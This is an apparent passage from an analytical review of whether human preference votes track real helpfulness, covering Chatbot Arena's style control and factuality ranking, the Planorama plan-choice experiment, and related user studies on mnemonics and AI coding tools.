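These figures look less impressive once one allows for how uneven the contests were. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the first expert chose it 89% of the time. Suppose both had picked it at those rates but had otherwise chosen at random, without reading the answers. They would still have agreed about 75% of the time, which is slightly more than they actually did. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

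| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo against | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 73% | 75% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 78% | 73% |
| Experts 1 and 2 | Llama-2-13B | 90% | 79% |
| Crowd and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83% | 71% |
| Experts 1 and 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 76% |

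The last column is rough because it treats every judgement as a win or a loss, with no ties. Still, it suggests that a single vote is rather weak evidence of which answer was better in that battle.

Unreliable single votes can still produce a reliable ranking. The crowd and the experts both put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of its two rivals, and the experts put it further ahead. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd's votes correspond to a lead of about 250 points and the experts' to between 330 and 370. Mostly random mistakes by voters would explain this difference, since random votes move every win rate towards 50%. In that case, the 39-point gap in the November table may understate the difference careful judges would see.

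The check can't show whether the crowd ranks closely matched models correctly. GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its rivals that a modest bias towards, say, longer answers would not have changed which model won, but such a bias could change the order of models separated by 39 points or less. The experts checked facts but, like the crowd, judged the answers without using them. Agreement between quick and careful readers therefore doesn't show that either group picks the answer that helps more.

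### Correcting for length and formatting

By 2024, some small, cheap models ranked surprisingly high. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for example, shared sixth place with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used a method that Arena calls style control to test whether the way these models presented their answers explained their high ranks.

The ordinary calculation explains each vote only by which two models took part. Style control adds four more explanations: differences in the answers' length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each of these, LMSYS divided the difference between the answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then put the four measures on a common scale and fitted everything at once:

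$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}\big)$$

The β terms are the models' scores before Arena converts them to the Elo-like scale. Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. If A's answers win mainly because they are longer, the calculation attributes the wins to length and lowers A's score.

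Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is longer by a typical amount beats an equally good model about 56% of the time. The leader had about the same advantage over the 22nd-ranked model in November 2026. The effect of length seems to have lasted, since LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable in its 2025 data.

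The correction moved some models a long way, both overall and on the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

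Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows it as a second column beside the main ranking. By 28 October 2026 it was the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. With style control, a 39-point lead means the leader would win 56% of votes if both answers had the same length and formatting. Its actual share may be higher or lower, depending on the usual length and formatting of each model's answers.

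LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It looked for patterns in existing votes and did not lengthen answers at random to test the effect. Answers can be longer because they contain padding or because they explain the reasoning, and the calculation doesn't separate the two. Style control may therefore lower a model's rating for extra length that helps people.

The two guides to fixing a dripping tap show how style control can go wrong. Guide B was longer and helped more people, but most readers chose Guide A. Because voters generally favour longer answers, style control treats Guide B's length as an advantage. Guide B lost despite that advantage, so style control would lower the score of the model that wrote it further than the votes did. The correction makes the ranking less sensitive to a few surface cues, but it doesn't measure which guide works.

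The correction also covers only the features Arena measures. The four original features do not include a confident tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. One could keep adding features, but for each one it would be unclear whether voters are right to like it. Warmth, for example, may be a distraction in an answer about tax but part of the help in an answer about grief.

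### Checking the facts as well

In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking that combines votes with automatic checks of the answers' claims. Arena reasoned that people may choose a well-presented answer without noticing that it is wrong, and that checking facts by hand is slow.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and uses software to split each answer into claims. It keeps only the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing a good job does not. AI agents that can search the web then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it already knows. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

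Arena then looks for the single set of scores that best fits the votes and the factuality results together. Apart from a small technical term, it minimises

$$\text{loss} = (1 - w) \times \text{loss on votes} + w \times \text{loss on factuality}$$

The ranking depends only on votes when w is 0 and only on factuality when w is 1. Arena set w to 0.25, which it considers high enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. Users have to switch on the factuality ranking, and as of July 2026 they could not change the weight.

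Arena has separate rules for answers that make no checkable claims, since they can't be wrong. If only one answer makes such claims and they are true on the whole, the factuality battle is a tie. If they are false on the whole, that answer loses. If neither answer makes any, Arena counts only the vote. A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by never making checkable claims, and Arena relies on voters to vote against such answers.

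Arena applied the method to over two million claims, from about 130,000 battles in its main text ranking and 40,000 in its ranking of models that can search the web. In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. Answers there averaged five claims each, and 87% of those claims were true, which leaves roughly two false claims for every three answers.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores with voters and their factuality scores, and describes the two as "largely orthogonal". As the weight on factuality rises, most of the models that voters like best lose points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally gained or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models generally fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Nearly every company's models became more popular with voters over time, but Arena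 found that only OpenAI's also became steadily more accurate.

This is good evidence that votes alone can't measure accuracy, but weaker evidence that voters ignore it. Some voters surely miss errors, as Chiang and colleagues found, but others may notice a small error and reasonably prefer the answer anyway. Arena's measure of factuality also lowers the correlation, because a model that refuses to say anything informative does well on factuality and badly with voters.

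Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what is most useful. It compares a detailed answer that is 90% true with a brief one that is entirely true, and suggests that people would prefer the brief one only when the stakes are extremely high. Averaging the claims also gives them equal weight, so a wrong date in a recipe's history counts as much as a wrong oven temperature.

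The check might also miss the fault in Guide A. A search agent could confirm everything the guide says about rubber washers, and the guide would still fail because the reader has a different kind of tap. An answer usually has to be accurate to help, but it also has to fit the person's situation, which nothing on the web describes.

### What a vote can show

Chiang and colleagues built Arena because they thought fixed tests were limited. Most tests rely on an answer key, but many requests don't have one. Test questions also leak onto the internet and into training data, so a model may do well because it has already seen them. Arena uses new questions chosen by real users. When the researchers sorted early prompts by subject, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

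This defence is a strong one. Arena voters know what they meant by their requests, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess what users meant. Someone who asked for a birthday poem for their sister can judge far better than a contractor whether it suits her. The prompts can also separate stronger models from weaker ones. When Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games but only 53% on requests for film recommendations.

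But the voters are self-selected. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, and warned that their prompts might not reflect how people use AI at work. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 26% of prompts involved programming, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half were in English. The battles drawn from ordinary chats since 2026 should make the voters somewhat more representative, although they still use a site known for comparing models.

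The vote also usually comes too early to reflect whether an answer worked. In the early data, conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges, so most people voted after reading one pair of answers. Some people who ask for code probably run both versions before voting, but people who ask for advice on a job interview can't try it until long after the vote.

LMArena released 140,000 conversations in 2025. Each record contains the full text, the vote, the category of the prompt and figures on length and formatting, but has no field for whether the user tried either answer before voting or whether it worked. Researchers can therefore use these records to correct the votes for length but not for helpfulness. For its newer ranking of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, Arena does record some of what users do next, such as downloading a file.

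Arena also has a commercial interest in its rankings. It sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks, and its changelog now explains changes in method to "the community and our customers". By April 2025, it had carried out more than 300 pre-release evaluations (Arena, 2025). Because Arena depends on the goodwill of the companies it ranks, it has a reason to avoid upsetting them, though this doesn't show that it has favoured anyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Arena's practices have benefited companies with proprietary models, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's figures.

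Outsiders can check part of this because Arena has published the software that calculates its scores, samples of its votes and the history of its leaderboards. Anyone who thinks length should count in a model's favour, or count more heavily against it, can recalculate the scores from the published votes and see how the order changes.

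## Testing whether preferred answers help: the Planorama experiment

Arena's published records include which answer each voter chose but not whether the answer worked. A researcher needs both facts about the same answers to find out whether people choose what helps them. Balepur and colleagues collected both on Planorama, a website they built where users chose between two plans for solving a problem and then tried to solve it with one of them. This section describes their design in detail because anyone running a similar test faces most of the same decisions.

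### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 150 trivia questions and 150 maths problems from GSM8k, a well-known set of school word problems. Answering a trivia question meant linking several facts, for example to find the number of stars on the flag of the country where the spouse of the "Wrecking Ball" singer is a citizen. The researchers picked questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, and checked them twice to correct ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

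For each question, one of four AI models from 2024 wrote two plans. The researchers prompted the model to keep the plans short and quick to follow, and not to give away the answer or any intermediate result. The two plans could differ in strategy, level of detail or number of steps. For "Where was the first tsar born?", a plan might begin with "Find the first tsar". Plans averaged about three steps, and the researchers checked them by hand.

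Each round then went like this:

1. The user reads the question and both plans, in random order, and picks the plan they expect to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marks a tie.
2. The site gives the user one of the two plans at random, whatever they chose.
3. The user works through that plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia.
4. The user submits an answer and, if it is wrong, can keep trying until 180 seconds have passed. The site records whether the first attempt was right and how long the user took.

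As with the two tap guides, random assignment kept the stronger users from all ending up with the same plan. If users had always received the plan they chose, they might also have tried harder with it. Because the site assigned plans regardless of users' choices, the researchers could compare people who got their preferred plan with people who didn't.

Reading both plans could have changed the results, since the rejected plan may have contained a useful idea. But a third of the users skipped the comparison, and their accuracy and speed did not clearly differ from everyone else's.

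The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. They received course credit or $1 per question, and the 12 who did best on accuracy and speed got another $50. The researchers excluded seven people who failed attention checks. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, meaning attempts to answer a question by following a plan. That is about 19 comparisons per question, but only about seven executions per plan.

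### Separating the plan from the person

With so few people using each plan, one plan may happen to get the better problem-solvers. Since nobody could fairly try both plans for the same question, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here an "item" is a question together with one of its plans. The chance that user j answers item i correctly on the first try is

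$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

θ is the user's skill and β the item's difficulty. γ measures how sharply success on the item depends on skill. The sigmoid σ, which the Bradley-Terry model uses to compare two answers, here compares a person with a problem.

Suppose γ is 1, Plan A has a difficulty of 0.5, and Plan B has a difficulty of −0.5, so B is more helpful. By chance, A goes to stronger users, with a skill of 1.5, and B goes to users with a skill of −0.5. Then 73% of A's users succeed but only 50% of B's, so anyone comparing the raw success rates would pick the wrong plan. The researchers can correct for this by estimating each person's skill from all the questions that person attempted, about 35 on average. Among users with the same skill of 0.5, B would work for 73% and A for 50%.

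The researchers also wanted to credit plans that save time. For correct answers, they modelled the logarithm of the time taken as

$$\log(\text{time}) = \mu + \gamma'_i(\beta'_i - \theta_j) + \text{random variation}$$

so that, in general, a harder item takes longer and a more skilled user is quicker. β′ and γ′ are rescaled versions of β and γ, which means that a single difficulty figure for each item has to account for both accuracy and speed. Since both plans in a pair are for the same question, the difference between their difficulties reflects the plans and not the question. The researchers labelled the plan with the lower difficulty as the more helpful one.

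### What people's choices predicted

The researchers first checked whether the plans helped at all. People who used a plan were generally faster and more accurate than people who turned down the plans and wrote their own. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the site didn't randomly assign people to these two groups. People may have turned plans down on questions they found confusing, for example.

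For each question, the researchers then took the plan with more votes as the preferred one and measured how often it was also the more helpful one. They ran the same test on three kinds of substitute for users' judgement: GPT-4o, which judged which plan would help a person more; six leading reward models, which scored the plans; and an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which tried out both plans with a calculator and a search tool like the users'.

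| Who or what picked the plan | Picked the more helpful plan, maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent, after trying both | 57.3% | 62.7% |

No method scored above 63%, where random guessing would score 50%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans.

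With 150 questions per subject, each figure has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. The users' 52.0% and 55.7% are therefore compatible with guessing, but also with being right about 60% of the time. The agent's 62.7% in trivia is implausibly high for guessing, even allowing for the number of methods the researchers tried. Having an agent try the trivia plans therefore gave some information about which ones would help people, so it is too strong to say that no proxy works. This makes sense for trivia, where a badly worded step can lead a person and an agent to the same wrong page.

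The six reward models agreed with each other on 73% to 91% of pairs, so their results are less informative than six independent tests would be. Nemotron did best in maths, at 60.0%, but worst in trivia, so its maths result may well have been luck. The models matched users' preferences somewhat better than they matched what helped users, as one would expect of models trained on preferences.

When choosing between plans for the agent, the reward models picked the plan that helped it more only 35% to 43% of the time, so a developer would have done better using the plans they rejected. In trivia, a likely reason is that the reward models tended to favour plans with more steps, while the agent did worse with those plans.

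### Did people at least choose well for themselves?

A majority vote could miss the better plan even if each person chose well for themselves. Someone comfortable with algebra may need a different plan from someone who isn't. If so, developers could fix the problem by learning each user's preferences separately.

Random assignment let the researchers compare people who received the plan they had picked with people who received the one they had rejected. They found little difference in accuracy or speed in either subject. This comparison is arguably the best evidence in the paper because it uses each person's own choice and result and doesn't depend on labelling one plan in each pair as better.

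The strength of the test depends on how much the plans differed. Suppose one plan in every pair works for 80% of users and the other for 60%. If people always picked the better plan, those who got their choice would succeed 20 percentage points more often than those who didn't. If people picked it 60% of the time, the difference would be only four points. Users who made comparisons probably account for around 1,500 executions in each subject, which is easily enough to detect a 20-point difference but only just enough to detect a four-point one. The test therefore makes it unlikely that people were good at choosing between plans that differed a lot, but they may have been slightly better than chance.

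### Speed and accuracy

The researchers asked users to pick the plan that would help them answer "more accurately/quickly", and the main result combines the two. In an appendix they also report how often the preferred plan was better on each measure:

| How the researchers identified the better plan | Matched users' choice, maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy on the first try | 49.7% | 53.0% |
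| Speed | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, with speed as a tie-break | 50.0% | 53.7% |

In maths, people did no better than chance at picking the more accurate plan, but they picked the faster one 61.3% of the time, which is above chance by more than the margin of error. The researchers treat this as another case of preferences failing to predict helpfulness. It could equally mean that people can partly predict how long a plan will take, since they can guess from its length, but not whether it will lead them to the right answer.

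*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, in which people chose between plans for an AI agent to limit harm. Evaluators favoured plans that were focused and quick to carry out, and tended to reject more comprehensive ones. A plan's likelihood of success had no detectable effect on their choices. These results describe only what people chose, so they can't show whether the chosen plans worked.

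If this pattern is common, how much it matters depends on the task. A quick plan that occasionally goes wrong may be the best choice for someone converting a recipe from cups to grams, but it would be a poor one for someone working out the dose of a medicine.

### What swayed the choices

To see what people were responding to, Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, how many words it shared with the question, how varied its vocabulary was, and how easy it was to read. They used the differences in these features between the two plans in each pair to predict which plan people preferred and which helped more.

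People preferred shorter plans. Each extra step cut a plan's lead in the vote by about 12 percentage points in maths, enough to turn an even split into roughly 44 to 56, and by about 8 points in trivia. People also preferred trivia plans that repeated words from the question. For maths, they preferred plans with a repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because wording like "find x, then find y" looks well organised.

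None of the five features predicted which plan helped more in maths. In trivia, shorter plans helped more, so users were partly right to prefer them. Overlap with the question had no clear effect on helpfulness in either subject.

The five features together explained only about 12% of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. The rest could include sensible judgements about the plan. The features explained far more of the variation in the AI models' preferences, 37% in maths and 58% in trivia. The comparison with helpfulness is also not quite fair, because each vote share is based on about 19 choices and each helpfulness estimate on about seven executions. A feature that made plans more helpful would look weaker in the helpfulness data because those estimates are noisier.

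Arena's voters favour longer answers, while Planorama's users favoured shorter plans. This may be because Arena voters usually only have to read the answer, whereas Planorama users knew they were about to carry out the plan while being timed. A length correction based on one kind of task could therefore adjust scores in the wrong direction on another.

People may also not know what makes them like a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Before rating, they had said how much they cared about seven qualities. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as rough text-based measures of those seven qualities. Like Arena votes, these ratings don't show whether a response helped.

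### How the preferred plans went wrong

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. The researchers read all 129. In one maths problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four one-point free throws and five two-point baskets. The task is to find how many three-pointers she averages per game.

Most users preferred a plan that works with totals for all 15 games:

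- Free throws bring 60 points and two-pointers 150, which leaves 135 points from three-pointers.
- That makes 45 three-pointers in total, or 3 per game.

The other plan starts by dividing:

- The player averages 23 points per game.
- Taking away 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

Both plans lead to the right answer, but everyone who used the second plan got it right on their first try, compared with only 30% of those who used the first. The researchers suspect that people chose the first plan because it follows the familiar advice to add things up before dividing. The first plan also involves larger numbers and makes it easier to forget that 135 is a number of points, not baskets. The paper contains an error at this step, giving the result of the subtraction as 45.

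On a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton, the preferred plan did worse for a different reason. One plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, perhaps because it sounds more specific. But five users who typed that phrase into the search tool landed on the page for *John Carter*, a notorious flop. Everyone who used the plainer plan got the answer right, compared with 67% of those who used the preferred one. Users could hardly have foreseen this from reading the plans.

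These cases show how a preferred plan can fail, but not how often each kind of failure happens. Each plan had about seven users, so some of the 129 pairs will be on the list only because the better plan's users happened to do badly. The researchers inferred the explanations about familiarity and catchy wording from the plans, and did not test them by varying the wording.

### Correct steps, wrong answers

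The researchers also asked whether the unhelpful plans were incorrect. If so, developers could check plans for errors with software and would not need votes or user studies. The researchers sorted 100 failed executions of the least helpful plans, some by users and some by the agent, by what went wrong. Most failures came from valid steps that the user or agent carried out badly. Faulty steps were less common, which is not surprising because the researchers had checked the plans beforehand.

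One plan told the user to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and the user counted six letters instead of seven. People could make that slip with any plan. The sample included only unhelpful plans, so it cannot show whether they cause more slips than helpful ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the plan was at fault. The researchers classed one failure as a copying mistake because the user had entered 81.78 without rounding it to 82. The figure matches a question about the average percentage of kernels that pop in three bags of popcorn, in which 60 of 75, 42 of 50 and 82 of 100 kernels popped. One plan was to average the three bags' percentages, which gives exactly 82%. The other was to pool all the kernels, which gives 184 out of 225, or 81.78%. If the user was following the second plan, they did fail to round, but they only needed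 to round because of the plan.

Despite these doubts, the basketball question shows that two correct plans can differ in how easily people make mistakes when using them, so checking plans for errors would miss part of what makes them helpful.

### How noisy is the label "more helpful"?

The margin of error of eight percentage points allows for the limited number of questions. It does not allow for mistakes in labelling one plan in each pair as the more helpful, and with about seven users per plan there must be many. (One table in the paper gives averages of 9.0 executions per plan in maths and 7.9 in trivia, but these are higher than the total of 4,388 implies.)

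Suppose again that one plan truly works for 80% of people and the other for 60%, and that seven people of equal skill try each. The better plan gets more right answers 71% of the time, the two tie 16% of the time, and the worse plan comes out ahead 13% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the label is right about 79% of the time. Someone who could infallibly identify the better plan would therefore agree with the label only 79% of the time, not 100%. The ceiling depends heavily on how different the plans are:

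| True success rates of the two plans | Highest score a perfect judge could expect |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 96% |
| 80% and 60% | 79% |
| 80% and 70% | 66% |

If most pairs were like those in the last row, a score of 63% would be close to the best possible. The researchers' labels are probably somewhat more accurate than that would imply, because they are also based on speed and adjusted for skill. But speed is not a very reliable measure. When the researchers fitted their model to the first 80% of each user's history and tested it on the rest, it predicted accuracy nearly as well as before, but its predictions of times were much worse.

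They also report that five separate runs of the calculation agreed on the more helpful plan in every pair. This shows that the calculation is stable, but all five runs used the same executions, so any error due to an unlucky group of users would appear in all of them.

The results also don't measure the true differences between plans. The researchers sorted the plans in each pair into a better and a worse one by how well their users did, and found a clear gap in accuracy and speed between the two groups. Sorting this way produces a gap even between equally good plans. If two plans both worked for exactly 80% of people and seven people tried each, the luckier plan would on average appear 16 percentage points more accurate.

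One can correct for wrong labels if one is willing to guess how common they are. If a judge picks the truly better plan with probability a, and the labels are right 79% of the time, the judge's expected score is

$$0.79\,a + 0.21\,(1 - a)$$

Across both subjects, users scored 53.8%, with a margin of error of about six points. By this formula, their true rate of picking the better plan would be about 57%, but it could be anywhere from slightly below chance to about 66%. The agent's 62.7% in trivia would correspond to a true rate of about 72%.

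### Shared mistakes or similar plans?

The true rate of 57% describes the majority of about 19 voters, so it already includes any gain in accuracy from pooling votes. If each voter independently had a 60% chance of picking the better plan, the majority would be right 81% of the time. With labels that are 79% accurate, it would score about 68%. The actual score was 53.8%, and the upper end of its margin of error was about 60%.

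So fairly accurate voters making independent errors about plans that differ by 20 percentage points can't explain this result. Many voters may have made the same mistake, as they seem to have done with the basketball question. Or most pairs may have differed by much less than 20 points. In that case the labels are close to random and nobody could have scored well, but the choice of plan also matters less.

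Both are probably true to some extent, and the published data could help tell them apart. One could randomly split each plan's users into two groups and check how often the groups agree on which plan is better. If they agreed only slightly more than half the time, most pairs must have been too similar for seven users per plan to show which was better.

More users per plan would improve the labels, but ranking two plans correctly 95% of the time would take about 27 users per plan when the true rates are 80% and 60%. With the same number of executions, the researchers could then have covered only about 80 questions, and the margin of error would have grown to 11 points. Covering many questions with a few users each is the stronger design for testing whether people choose better than chance, though deciding which of two particular plans to give to the public requires many more users per plan.

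### What the result applies to

The two plans in each pair came from the same model and prompt, and the researchers had checked both for quality. They were therefore more alike than many of the pairs people see on Arena or when labelling training data, where one answer may be plainly wrong or may not address the request. People are much better at judging such pairs. Balepur and colleagues included two comparisons with one clearly incorrect plan to check attention, and only seven people failed these or the similar checks during the tasks. A developer whose models still make blatant errors can learn a lot from preferences. The experiment is more relevant to a developer choosing between two good answers, which is increasingly the usual situation.

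Each task had a single correct answer, so success was easy to measure. The researchers leave open how to measure help with writing and other tasks where success is harder to verify. Users were also working against a three-minute limit for a bonus, which gave them an extra reason to like short plans.

The plans were also unusual for AI answers, because the models had instructions not to solve the problem. Someone who asks a chatbot a school maths question today expects the answer and doesn't need a plan. The experiment is closer to requests where the person has to do the work, such as repairing a tap, preparing for an interview or learning to solve problems unaided. Newer models may write better plans, but people wouldn't necessarily get better at choosing between them.

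Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models or published a rebuttal. The closest recent study is *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people built spreadsheets with an AI agent, once with a mode that asks questions and agrees on a plan with the user before starting, and once without it. People rated the planning mode higher on collaboration and support for creativity, and needed fewer rounds of corrections with it, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different.

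The participants judged a tool they had just used rather than choosing between two plans they had read, so this is not a replication. With only 24 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in quality. Fewer rounds of corrections may be a benefit that isn't visible in the finished spreadsheet.

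## What other studies of users found

Planorama tested two kinds of question under a time limit, and its measure of helpfulness was noisy. Other researchers have compared what people liked or believed with how they fared when they learned vocabulary, wrote code or asked for advice. Some of these studies resemble preference data more closely than others. In the vocabulary study, as on Planorama, people chose between two answers and the researchers measured how well each one worked. In one programming study and a study of personal advice, researchers compared groups that were given different models or styles of answer. The rest mostly compare a belief with a result, such as how much time people thought AI had saved them with how much it actually saved. They are less direct evidence about RLHF, because someone can be wrong about how much AI helps overall and still recognise the better of two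 answers.

### Learning vocabulary

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier study from the research group behind Planorama, tested memory aids (mnemonics) that link a difficult English word to a simpler one that sounds similar. "Benevolent", for example, sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to study words from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school.

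A language model had written two mnemonics for each word, and the app collected three kinds of evidence about them:

- When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of the two mnemonics and asked for a rating from 1 to 5.
- The word then stayed in the pile until the student got it right, and the app counted the attempts. The researchers treated the mnemonic whose users needed fewer attempts as the one that helped more.
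- When a student got a word right, the app showed both mnemonics and asked which would help them learn best.

Leaving out ties, the researchers checked how often each two kinds of evidence favoured the same mnemonic:

| Evidence compared | Agreement | Pairs of mnemonics |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and rating | 67.5% | 80 |
| Rating and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choice and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

Students' choices and ratings agreed with each other fairly often, but neither matched which mnemonic helped students learn more often than chance. The lowest rate of agreement, 40.7%, was 24 of 59 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 53%. So the students may have been guessing, and the study doesn't show that they systematically picked the worse mnemonic.

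The learning results were even noisier than Planorama's. Each pair had about 3.6 records of each kind, or roughly two students' learning results per mnemonic. Suppose 70% of students answer correctly on their next attempt with one mnemonic and 50% with the other. If two students use each and ties don't count, the better mnemonic comes out ahead only 73% of the time. Students who picked the better one 60% of the time would then match the measured result in about 55% of pairs. That is just outside the margin of error for choices and well inside the margin for ratings. The students were clearly not excellent judges of mnemonics, but they could have been slightly better than chance.

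The researchers also compared each student's rating of a mnemonic with the number of attempts that student then needed. If students could tell what helped them, high ratings would go with few attempts, but the correlation was only −0.06. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the number of attempts also depends on the word and the student's memory. The app measured learning only within a study session, so a mnemonic that helped a student finish the session quickly may not have helped them on the day of the exam.

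The researchers still used the students' opinions. They argue that a mnemonic should be both effective and likeable, partly because a bizarre or offensive one might still be memorable. They assumed that each mnemonic has a single hidden level of effectiveness that influences choices, ratings and learning. They estimated this level from all three and used DPO to train a model on the result. Two experts judged the model's mnemonics about as good as GPT-4's. A single level of effectiveness is a strong assumption when choices and learning barely agree, and the experts' verdict was also an opinion based on reading the mnemonics rather than a measure of learning.

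### What programmers accepted and what saved them time

Companies that sell AI coding tools can easily record how often programmers accept a suggestion or copy code from an answer. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these signals identify the models that make programmers faster. The researchers gave 243 people, four-fifths of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without AI. Everyone else used a single model, which either suggested code as they typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for a GPT-4o group that they added later.

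Three models appeared in both forms: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 34-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's CodeLlama. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
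| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

Programmers with the larger CodeLlama saved about a minute per task, while those with the smaller one saved no time. Yet programmers accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it lower afterwards. The researchers conclude that programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance".

This conclusion rests mainly on one model. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, and only the two CodeLlama models are in the wrong order. The difference in their acceptance rates is unreliable, since a gap at least that large would appear about 19% of the time if the true rates were equal. Each condition had only about 25 to 35 people, and only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time. Three models are too few to establish a correlation or to rule one out.

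The comparison between chat and autocomplete is better evidence that ratings can mislead. People worked about equally fast with either one when the underlying model was the same, but they rated chat as clearly more helpful. Each person used only one of the two, so nobody compared them directly. The study also measured productivity by the number of tasks completed, but no model produced a statistically significant increase, so this measure couldn't show whether chat helped more.

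The programmers had understandable reasons for disliking the larger CodeLlama. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete version were complaints that it lacked context, compared with about a third for the other models. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. A company might reasonably fix these annoyances even if they don't affect how long a task takes. But a company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would pick the smaller one, which saved people no time.

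### How much time programmers thought they saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

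The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a saving, with economists putting it at 39% and machine-learning researchers at 38%.

These developers had used the tools for hours and knew how each task had turned out, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, the owner of a dripping tap who has tried only Guide A cannot observe how the repair would have gone with another guide.

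The developers could also ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help. If they had used it only where it saved time, being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down. They may have misjudged when it would help, or they may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. In the second case their choices were reasonable, but their estimates of the time saved were still wrong.

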